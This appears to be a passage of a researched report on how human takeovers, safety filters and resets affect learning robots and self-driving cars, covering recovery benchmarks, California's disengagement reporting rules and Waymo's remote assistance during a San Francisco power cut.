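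The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't carry over to large neural networks. They require a separate table entry for each state, which a network doesn't have, and infinitely many visits to every state, which no real system can make. Many robots now learn by methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible.

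However, the effect of crediting proposed actions does appear in neural networks. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with PPO, a popular direct method. The overseer was a *safety filter*, a program that replaces dangerous commands with the nearest safe ones. PPO has to learn from the actions its own policy proposed, so the filter is effectively part of its environment. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with the size of each correction.

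| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |

The maximum score was 250. With the filter on, the drones with the lightest and heaviest penalties had about the same results in this table, but without it, the drone with the lightest penalty could barely follow the path. On average, the heaviest penalty removed most of the dependence on the filter, though that drone's scores without the filter varied widely. Every drone broke some safety limits when the filter was off.

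A penalty does not always work. In a computer game in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents lost 100 points for each action that a similar filter blocked. When they played without the filter, they all still did worse than an agent that had trained without one. The paper suggests that penalizing actions that might lead to trouble later made it harder for the agents to learn which actions caused it directly.

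Learning algorithms may come to rely on human overseers. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a study of self-driving cars that learn under human supervision, warns that unrestricted takeovers can make the car too dependent on people and cause it to fail when tested alone. The study's method adds a penalty at the first moment of each takeover.

Some researchers accept that the system depends on the overseer and keep the overseer in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained under an ideal filter can perform as well as the best safe policy, provided it runs with the same filter afterwards. The filter must block every action that could make a later failure unavoidable, and nothing else. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to competitive games between robots, again provided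 the same filter stays in place. Safe interruptibility does the opposite and prepares the system for the overseer's absence. Relying on the overseer makes sense when it is a program that runs on board, but a remote operator can lose the connection.

Networks with memory raise a problem that the tables leave out. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones whose networks keep a running summary of past observations. During an override, the training gave the drone's proposed action no direct credit or blame. But the part of the network that estimates future reward still learned from the whole flight, so an action just before a takeover could get credit for the overseer's work.

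The researchers then flew each drone twice through the same simulated traffic, once with an override and once without. In about 15% of the pairs, the drone collided after getting control back but did not collide in the uninterrupted flight. The drone's memory was part of the problem. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone in the position it would have reached without interruption, collisions rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory at handback made matters worse, because the drone also lost useful information.

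Showing the network which actions someone else had chosen helped, and the best design cut these collisions by 74%. In a small test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, an override made the ordinary drone fail a flight it would otherwise have completed in about 65% of the pairs. For the three redesigned drones, this happened in 21% to 25% of the pairs.

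## How much worse do robots perform in states they seldom handle alone?

A robot is likely to lack practice in hard states if humans usually take over there. To find out how badly it performs in those states, researchers have to put it in them and let nobody help. Two research groups did this in 2026 with simulated robot arms, using policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Policies that almost always finished a task from its *nominal start*, the ordinary starting state before anything has gone wrong, did far worse when they started in the middle of a botched attempt.

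### Starting in the middle of trouble

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 situations in which something had gone wrong, such as the arm losing its grip, reaching for the wrong object or knocking something out of place. Half came from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, which are both suites of simulated tasks.

The researchers took some situations from policies' own failed runs and created others by adding random noise to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps. When a kind of trouble was rare on LIBERO, people steered the arm into it by hand and then finished the task to show that it was possible. Three annotators watched each run and marked the point after which it never got back on track. If a policy later recovered by itself, they discarded the point.

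Four policies then tried each situation five times. The researchers kept a situation only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded, which removed those that were nearly trivial or nearly hopeless.

To recreate a situation, the simulator starts the task normally and replays the recorded actions up to the marked point. The arm and the objects have to end up within 2 mm of where they were. The policy being tested then takes control, with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. These are the results for 200 LIBERO test situations:

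| Policy | Success from nominal starts | Success from troubled states | Helped screen the situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% | Yes |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% | No |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% | No |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% | Yes |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% | Yes |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% | Yes |

UnifoLM, the policy with the best ordinary score, lost about 51 points, while π0.5 lost about 30 and recovered most often. The 95% confidence intervals on the recovery rates are ±5 to 7 points.

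The screening exaggerates the drop for the four policies used in it, because it removed situations that they nearly always handled. But Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM, which were not used in the screening, still lost 46 and 43 points. On RoboTwin, the two policies not used in the screening fell from 84% to 60% and from 81% to 49%. π0.5, which was used in the screening, barely changed on RoboTwin, going from 34.5% to 32.6%, but only because it is poor at the ordinary tasks too.

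The annotators chose points where a run had gone wrong and never recovered, so these figures don't measure the chance of failing after an ordinary mistake. Only 42 of the 200 LIBERO situations came from undisturbed runs. The other 158 required added noise or human intervention.

Ordinary LIBERO scores are a poor measure of how well a policy recovers from mistakes, partly because of time limits. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) points out that the limits in one widely used software library leave as few as 15 spare steps on the long tasks. A policy that makes a mistake on one of these tasks has little time to correct it.

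### Failing at one's own mistakes

All 200 RoboTwin test situations came from the failed runs of four policies, so Li and colleagues could compare how each policy did on its own failures and on the others'. The last two columns show averages calculated from their published results.

| Policy that failed | Situations | Its success on its own failures | Other five policies' success on the same situations | Its success on the other three policies' failures |
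|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | 48.5% | 54.2% |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | 56.5% | 48.5% |
| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | 50.9% | 44.2% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% |

Much of this gap could come from how the researchers chose the situations. Each situation listed as a policy's own was one where that policy had already failed once, because the annotators discarded any point from which it recovered. Suppose a policy's chance of recovery is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across situations, averaging 50%. If we keep only the situations where its first try failed, its average on later tries falls to 33%, because the remaining situations tend to be harder. If it instead always recovers from half the situations and never from the other half, the average falls to 0%. Selection alone could therefore produce rates as low as 17%, and we can't tell from the published results how much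 of the gap it explains.

The screening also adds a bias. If a policy failed all five of its screening attempts, the situation was kept only if the other three screeners succeeded at least twice in total. However, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA neither supplied nor screened the RoboTwin situations, and they recovered in 49% and 60% of cases. So the higher success of other policies doesn't depend on their having helped choose the situations.

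The policies mostly failed again on new attempts, so their first failures were not just bad luck. Yet almost none of the situations were hopeless, since only one of the 400 across both suites was too hard for all six policies. It is still unproven that a policy does worse in a situation *because* its own actions led there. Researchers could test this by placing a different policy in the same situations, keeping those where it also fails once, and comparing the two policies on further attempts.

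On LIBERO the groups are much smaller, with 5 to 16 situations each. Two of the four policies did worse on their own failures than any other policy did, and the other two showed no such pattern.

### Small slips and bigger repairs

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades failures by how much repair they require. Its 2,178 situations came from failed runs of several policies on LIBERO, without added noise. At the first level, the arm only has to repeat an action, such as a missed grasp. At the second, it has to change the action, for example by approaching a shifted bowl from another side. At the third, it must first reposition a displaced object, and at the fourth, it must clear away something that was not part of the task.

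Across six policies and four groups of tasks, success at the first level ranged from 7% to 57%. At the fourth level it never exceeded 12.4%, and in the largest group of tasks it was zero for all six policies. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of one group of tasks from standard starting states, but 15.6% of the recovery trials based on those tasks. In one run, an arm missed a bowl but still carried its empty gripper to the plate.

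Part of the drop comes from the test. Liu and colleagues shifted the objects by up to 2 cm before each trial and started half the trials with the gripper forced shut, which seldom happens in ordinary runs. The harder levels also had fewer examples.

The researchers then recorded 3,184 human rescues and mixed them into the training data of two policies, where they made up 40% of the frames. For one policy, GR00T N1.5, average recovery rose from 17.8% to 21.2% and ordinary success from 86.5% to 87.2%. The small gain may mean that unfamiliarity isn't the whole problem, but it could also be because the training covered only about half of the data once, and because the policy learned from people's rescues instead of practising its own.

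### The arm that froze

Neither benchmark varies how people supervise a robot, but a small experiment with a real arm comes closer to doing so. In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained an arm on several tasks, including plugging in a USB connector. In one version, people corrected the arm while it learned. In the other, a program compared the arm's camera images with those from 20 expert runs. Only when they differed by more than a set amount did the program call on an AI model that processes images and text, which could guide the gripper towards better positions.

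The researchers then mapped how much future reward each policy's network predicted at different gripper positions. The human-corrected arm had a narrow corridor of high values leading to the socket, surrounded by values near zero. In the test case they illustrate, it stopped outside the corridor, where no direction was rated better than another, and stayed there. The other arm had a broad funnel of high values and moved back towards the socket from the same place.

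Chen and colleagues attribute the corridor to people demonstrating only the most direct paths, whereas the other arm had to fix small misalignments by itself. The theory of takeovers would predict this, but the evidence is limited. Each success rate comes from 10 trials, the paper reports no repeat training runs, and it shows only one case of freezing.

The two versions differed in more than the timing of corrections. Humans helped one version and an AI model helped the other. The AI-guided version also blocked movements outside a box around the socket and stored boxes that had worked before. The AI model was also a less capable helper. It failed all 10 attempts to insert the plug on its own, so the arm it guided may have had to learn the last few millimetres for itself, while a person could have finished the insertion.

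### Resets have a similar effect

In robot learning, *resets* are an older practice than takeovers. Every few seconds or minutes, a person or a simulator puts the robot back at the start so it can try again. Like a takeover, a reset takes the robot out of whatever odd situation it has reached.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) mapped where simulated robots went with and without frequent resets. Robots that were reset often stayed near the starting positions and the goals. Those that had to undo the task themselves before trying again strayed farther. A gripper drifted into the corners of its table, and a four-legged robot wandered well away from its targets.

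This wandering made some policies more robust. When the researchers started the gripper's task from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two policies trained with few resets lost 14.3% and 2%. But from the usual starts, training with frequent resets gave the best or joint best result on five of the six tasks, averaged over five training runs. Without resets, robots often got stuck in places where they learned nothing useful.

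People tend to take over when a robot is in difficulty, whereas a scheduled reset happens regardless. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer parallel to human takeover. Simulated robots learning to drive around obstacles normally go back to a new start after every collision. In the alternative version, the robot received the same penalty for its first collision but carried on from where it had hit, and was reset only after a second collision. Both versions used the same network, rewards and number of training steps, with 10 training runs each.

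In unfamiliar surroundings, robots that were reset after every collision succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 80% for robots given one extra chance. The robots that were reset immediately often failed in narrow passages. This is fairly good evidence that removing a learner from trouble can leave it less able to handle that kind of trouble, though the effect was modest. The evidence is stronger for tight spaces than for recovery from contact, because the training data left out the first collision-free step after each collision. Allowing 50 collisions before a reset was worse than resetting after every one, probably because the data filled up with near-identical failures.

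Larger policies show the same trade-off. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two pretrained robot models a series of simulated tasks in the same scene, so that without a reset, each task began in the state the previous one left. Both models reached 65% success when the scene was reset before every task, but 0% and 2% when it was reset only every 32 tasks, and objects ended up on the floor or out of reach. For one model, resetting the scene whenever it had become hopeless raised success from 14% to 64%.

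A moderate amount of mess during training helped. In a longer comparison, Wu and colleagues reset the scene either before every task or after every four, and returned the arm to its usual pose between tasks. Models trained with fewer resets did about 4 to 9 points better in crowded layouts that neither version had trained on, and they were also better at doing several tasks in a row.

The effect of a reset also depends on where it puts the robot. Simulators can start a robot in the middle of a task, for example with an object already in its grip. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents *OmniReset*, a method that uses such varied starts to teach long handling tasks. So resets narrow a robot's experience only when they keep returning it to the same few places, as when an operator always hands back control on clear, flat pavement.

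### Did the takeovers cause the weakness?

These experiments show that robots often fail in states outside their usual experience, but they provide much less evidence about whether human takeovers cause that lack of experience. Liu and colleagues tested six policies that had all learned from the same 6,193 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, and nobody had habitually taken over from them during that training.

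Troubled states may also be harder for anyone. When a human operator took control in 50 of the LIBERO situations collected by Li and colleagues, the success rate was 82%. That is well above most of the policies' scores on the full set, but the human's failures suggest that some of the drop reflects difficulty rather than inexperience. Design also matters, as Liu and colleagues found that recovery got worse when the arm executed more preplanned movements between observations.

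Takeovers might even make a robot better at recovery. *BEE* (2026), a study of robots learning with human help, notes that takeovers in failure-prone states provide corrections that a robot exploring alone would rarely find. A fair experiment would have to separate the benefit of these corrections from the harm of giving the robot less practice on its own.

A simulator makes this comparison possible because software can copy a scene at the moment of a takeover. Two robots would start with the same policy and learn by the same method. At each takeover, the overseer would carry out the rescue in a copy of the scene, and the robot would learn from the recording. One robot would then resume from the end of the rescue, as it would under habitual takeover. The other would also continue by itself from the moment the overseer stepped in. Both would get the same number of rescues, and the first robot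 would get extra steps in ordinary states to match the second's additional practice.

Teegavarapu and colleagues used their records of real interventions to build a program that simulates a human overseer. Like the people they observed, it tends to step in when progress stalls. Its corrections come from a partly trained policy, to imitate the imperfect corrections people make. Six learning methods ranked in the same order in tests with the program as in tests with real people.

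After training, the researchers would remove the overseer and test both robots from normal starting states and from a shared set of troubled states. The troubled states should come from a third policy, and the researchers should choose them without knowing whether that policy later recovered. If the practising robot did better in the troubled states but not from normal starts, the rescued robot's lack of practice would be the likely cause. If the two did equally well, the rescues would have taught the rescued robot enough. The researchers could train another pair of robots with equally frequent rescues at random moments to test how much it matters that people step in mostly when things are hard.

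The test would have to be large. If the effect were only about 6 points, as in the collision study by Wang and colleagues, 200 troubled states would probably be too few, and the researchers would need many training runs of each robot.

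## What do records of drivers taking over from self-driving cars show?

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report takeovers. The reports cover millions of miles of real traffic, but each one describes a moment when the car stopped driving itself, so it doesn't show what the car would have done next. This limits what we can learn from the reports about how the cars cope with difficult situations.

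### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a *disengagement* as either the self-driving mode switching off because of a detected failure in the technology, or the test driver switching it off because safe operation required immediate manual control. For cars with no driver on board, switching the mode off counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

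The California Code of Regulations required every company with a testing permit to file a report each year. For each disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, say whether the car had a driver at the time, and describe the cause in plain language. It also had to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. Companies had to include each car's monthly mileage, but they did not have to state what the software was about to do when it was disengaged.

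The reports left out a lot of driving. Companies did not report disengagements in simulation, on private roads or in other states, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They also did not report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together logged only about 23 million test miles in roughly the same period, so the reports must have left out most of Waymo's driving.

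The last full year ran from December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles, including 4.192 million with no driver on board. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives these figures from the DMV's data for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
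| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that criticises Nuro's planned taxi service with Uber, treats the table as a ranking. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Most disengagements reflect a person's judgement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that drivers initiated 86% of disengagements on average, some of them purely out of caution. Only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description of the event, which suggests that companies mostly reused stock phrases. The study sorted the causes into problems with locating the car, perceiving its surroundings, predicting what others would do, planning, control and the system as a whole, plus a category for causes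 outside the driving system. According to the study, these labels generally describe what the car did inadequately rather than the root cause.

### Why a falling rate proves little

Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles in a year and pass roadworks 2,000 times. The test drivers take over at 5% of the roadworks and another 5 times elsewhere, which makes 105 disengagements, or one per 952 miles. The next year, the cars drive just as far with the same software and equally cautious drivers, but pass only 500 roadworks. The drivers take over 30 times, or once per 3,333 miles. If the company then hires nervous drivers who take over at every roadworks, the figure drops to one disengagement per 198 miles, even though the software still handles roadworks no better or worse than before.

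These numbers are invented, but real ones are just as hard to interpret. Nuro's cars averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The Robot Report notes that the published figures don't show what kind of driving the cars did, and that companies testing on quieter roads run into fewer problems than those in busy city centres.

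Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reported that Waymo had improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, but called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams report different things. Seven years later the figure was 19,234, less than twice as high. By then Waymo had gone from testing to more than a million passenger trips a month in California. One plausible explanation for the small increase is that Waymo moved the driving it had mastered to its deployment permit, leaving the harder or newer work in the test reports. If so, the cars could have improved much more than the rate did.

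The mix of test driving also changes from year to year. In the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), cars with no driver on board account for 12% of the previous year's test miles. A year later their share was nearly half. Nobody in these cars can take the wheel on a hunch, so this shift alone could reduce disengagements per mile.

Early takeovers are the most serious problem for measuring competence, as they were with the delivery robot at the kerb. If a test driver brakes for a wobbling cyclist three seconds before the software would have needed to, the company files the same entry whether the software was about to slow down or had not noticed the cyclist.

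### The seconds around a takeover

Video and vehicle data can show much more about a takeover than a one-line description. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) published 16,446 clips of people taking over from driver-assistance systems in everyday use, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off. These cars are less automated than those in California's reports. The system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

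About 60% of the clips show the driver turning, changing lanes, or stopping for something like a red light. Many of these are clear cases of habitual takeover, because the driver was doing something the system could not do. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

To find dangerous moments, they separately screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 metres per second and picked out those with at least one of nine warning signs. These signs included coming within two seconds of a collision at current speeds, braking harder than 5 m/s², drifting more than 0.85 metres from the lane's centre, and turning the steering wheel faster than in about 98% of cases. Reviewers then watched 749 cases and labelled what they saw, sometimes giving a case several labels.

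| Situation | Cases | Share of the 749 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp curve | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle alongside or nearby | 107 | 14.3% |
| Another vehicle suddenly cutting in | 82 | 10.9% |
| Merging, splitting or changing lanes on the road ahead | 69 | 9.2% |
| Lane markings hard to see | 58 | 7.7% |
| Oncoming traffic | 29 | 3.9% |

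In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the video shows a vehicle ahead that is missing from the recorded signals, appears in them late or doesn't match them. That could mean the assistance system had not registered the vehicle properly. Wang and Zhou don't draw that conclusion, because they couldn't tell from the recordings which sensor or program was responsible and had no access to the internal choices of factory-fitted systems.

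The researchers chose cases in a way that favours late takeovers. Eight of the nine warning signs use only data from the moment of disengagement onwards, so they partly measure how sharply the driver reacted. A driver who sees stationary traffic far ahead and brakes early and gently may trigger none of them, even if the system would have driven straight into the queue. The table therefore shows where drivers reacted sharply, but as the researchers point out, it can't show how common each situation is in ordinary driving.

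Danger often peaks after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. So the outcome of a close call depends heavily on the driver's braking.

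The study does offer some evidence that people take over when the system is doing badly by human standards. The researchers fitted a simple model to the way drivers braked after taking over. They used it to simulate what a human would have done in each second before the takeover, and compared that with what the car did. When the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the simulated human, the driver was more likely to disengage the system. At a gap of 50 metres, each extra half metre per second of closing speed went with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. The comparison also included stretches where drivers left the system on. However, comparing the car with the simulated human improved predictions of disengagement only slightly, and a driver's discomfort doesn't prove that the car was going to crash.

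### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Wang and Zhou state that their data can't show how a situation would have developed if the system had stayed on. A company that owns the driving software can try to estimate this in a simulator. Engineers load the recording, start just before the driver intervened, remove the driver's actions and let the software carry on. They then check whether the simulated car hits anything, or how close it comes.

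A replay that starts at the recorded switch-off could include some of the driver's help. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering in Wang and Zhou's data, the driver had begun to act before the system registered as off, though the typical gap was only 0.08 seconds. The engineers also need the software version that was in the car that day, since a newer version may act differently.

The hardest part is simulating other road users, because the recording only shows how they moved while the human was driving. This may not matter much for a vehicle ahead, whose driver seldom reacts to the car behind. But a pedestrian who stepped into the road because the test driver braked might have stayed on the kerb if the car had kept going. The simulator then needs a model of how pedestrians behave, and the accuracy of the result depends on that model.

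Wang and Zhou's tests of their braking model show roughly how quickly such errors build up. When they supplied the real movements of the vehicle ahead, the median error in the predicted gap was 0.35 metres over one second and 1.34 metres over five. When the model had to predict those movements as well, the five-second error rose to 1.84 metres. A company avoids some of this error because it can run its own software instead of approximating it, but it still has to guess what other people would have done. An error of a metre or two can make the difference between a near miss and a crash in the simulation.

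A crash-free replay that covers only a few seconds is also weak evidence of competence, because the car may have stopped safely in a place where it would then have been stuck. The recorded camera images become less useful as the simulated car strays further from the real car's path, so the simulator has to generate the missing views. Replays are therefore likely to be least reliable when the software behaves very differently from the human driver, which is when engineers most need them.

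### What replaced the reports in April 2026

The California DMV had planned to make disengagement reports more detailed. A passage that the DMV later struck from its *Express Terms* (2026) would have required monthly reports with the exact location, the software version, a main cause chosen from a list, and what happened afterwards. It would also have explicitly covered any takeover that the test driver thought appropriate. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the industry was united against expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The DMV agreed, and on 28 April 2026 it dropped disengagement reports altogether.

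Three of the new measures bear on situations that people used to handle:

| Measure | What triggers a report | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Where the technology breaks down | Takeovers out of caution, with no malfunction |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it | What the car does with nobody in the seat | Stops that end after remote advice |
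| Hard braking | A car driving itself brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Sudden reactions by the software | Braking by a driver who has taken over, and slower streets |

Companies must also report their mileage, crashes and any notices from police about traffic violations. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

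The DMV's main argument for the change is that disengagements included precautionary and routine interventions, which revealed little about safety. The old rule covered only technology failures and takeovers that safe operation required, but drivers often can't tell whether a takeover is strictly necessary, and companies evidently interpreted the rule differently. Publishing the rate also gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, since that could improve the figure.

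The biggest gain is that immobilisation reports also cover cars operating under a deployment permit. They record how long the car was stuck, what people tried before someone moved it by hand, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. Because no driver was there to step in, they show how the system itself behaved in a hard situation, which the old reports seldom did.

San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA (2025), did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but it found serious faults in the replacements. It warned that a car waiting for a remote worker's answer might not count as immobilised, even after 30 minutes. The final definition still sets no time limit. If companies read it as excluding these waits, a car could stop for advice at every confusing junction without producing any immobilisation reports.

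The agency also pointed out that almost no streets in San Francisco, apart from freeways, have speed limits of 35 mph or more. The hard-braking measure therefore leaves out most of the places where the cars meet pedestrians and cyclists. Even on faster roads, the SFMTA notes, hard braking can be an excellent response to a surprise or the result of earlier careless driving. And if a test driver habitually brakes first, the software has no chance to brake hard, so the driver's caution can improve the measure.

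The definition of a system failure matters most for habitual takeovers. In the roadworks example, companies would no longer have to report takeovers by drivers who don't trust the car, unless they decided that the system was malfunctioning at the time. The SFMTA called the new term "entirely subjective" and potentially worse than the old one. The rule does include cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". A company must also report a failure even if its simulation of the event ends without a crash, but the company first decides whether the event was a failure.

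The new rules make it easier to judge cars that already drive alone, but harder to find where cars with test drivers still depend on them. The DMV's abandoned draft would have been more useful for finding this dependence. With locations and software versions, an analyst could have seen whether drivers kept taking over at the same junction and whether they stopped after an update. Only a test without the drivers' help would show whether those takeovers had been necessary.

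## What happens when driverless cars cannot get human help in time?

Driverless taxis have no test driver to take the wheel, but staff in remote centres still respond to their requests for guidance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymo's cars soon sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly. The incident left a rare public record of what driverless cars do when human help comes late.

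### How remote assistance works

Waymo's letter to Markey describes how a request for help normally runs:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and its software sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The assistant reviews the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path.
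4. Meanwhile, the software stays in control of the car. It usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives.
5. If the answer does arrive first, the software can follow it, delay it or reject it. The assistant then becomes available to other cars.

Waymo says its cars get an answer within seconds on average. In one example, the software held off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Other companies divide the work differently. A Motional car stops and proposes a plan, which the human assistant can approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area.

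In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes. Delays matter much more here, because a car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. An answer about whether a road is closed rarely goes out of date that quickly.

Driverless cars have to avoid collisions without help from remote assistants. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

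The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though the company says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, but it can begin only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. All seven (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to say how often their cars get help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

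Some of the companies' letters explain why they withhold figures on requests for human help. Waymo calls the figures trade secrets and adds that the number of requests reveals little because the cars often don't need the answer. May Mobility argues that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by requests per mile, and California's old disengagement reports had similar problems. But a company could publish how often its cars stop and cannot continue until somebody answers.

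About 90% of remote interactions with Motional's cars involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% did by 2026. Motional credits better lane changing and avoidance. If the number of other requests per mile stayed the same, requests about obstacles must have fallen by more than 99%. But if other requests multiplied, obstacles could be prompting as many requests per mile as before. We can't tell which happened because Motional's figures don't include the number of requests per mile.

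Motional also says the paths its assistants review can become training data. Remote help might therefore reduce a car's weakness over time, although the letter reports no experiment measuring this.

Markey's office was also concerned about delays and staffing. Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds from Motional's cars to its assistants. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but says no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence rather than an American one.

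The companies say their cars can reach a safe state if the connection fails. Markey's office replies that a car that has to stop when it loses contact still relies on people. Both can be right, since a car may be able to pull over safely by itself but need a person's help to finish the trip.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo (2026) gave its account of the power cut in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services. The cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

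Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, the software also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and the car waits for the answer.

Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, the company started returning cars to the depot because some of its buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and the assistants took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

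During those 11 hours, Waymo's cars had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% ended with the car driving on in self-driving mode. In the others, at most 63, people had to retrieve the car, though some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves.

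The 96% figure would include a car that waited five minutes for an assistant to say "yes" and then drove off, so it doesn't show that the cars solved these problems alone.

Waymo says its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules. It also warns against treating the 1,593 stops as a measure of the cars' effect on traffic. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead. Without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the assistance it received.

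These caveats are fair, but the filing leaves out the numbers needed to check Waymo's conclusion: how many dark junctions the cars crossed without trouble, how many requests they sent, and how many of the stops happened at dark lights. When the commission asked how long the stops had lasted, Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

The filing suggests that the cars could drive through a dark junction, but that their software sometimes would not decide to do so until a person confirmed it. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers, because they could still get stuck on the rest.

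Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they can't maintain a stable connection to an assistant. This may not have helped in the power cut either, because many of the waiting cars may have had a working connection but no assistant answering their requests.

Waymo described two improvements. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many requests they send. The second change addresses the cars' dependence on people more directly, but the filing includes no test of how the cars behave when nobody answers.

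### When many cars need help at once

A power cut could quickly overwhelm a remote centre. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took an assistant 30 seconds, they could clear about 140 requests a minute.

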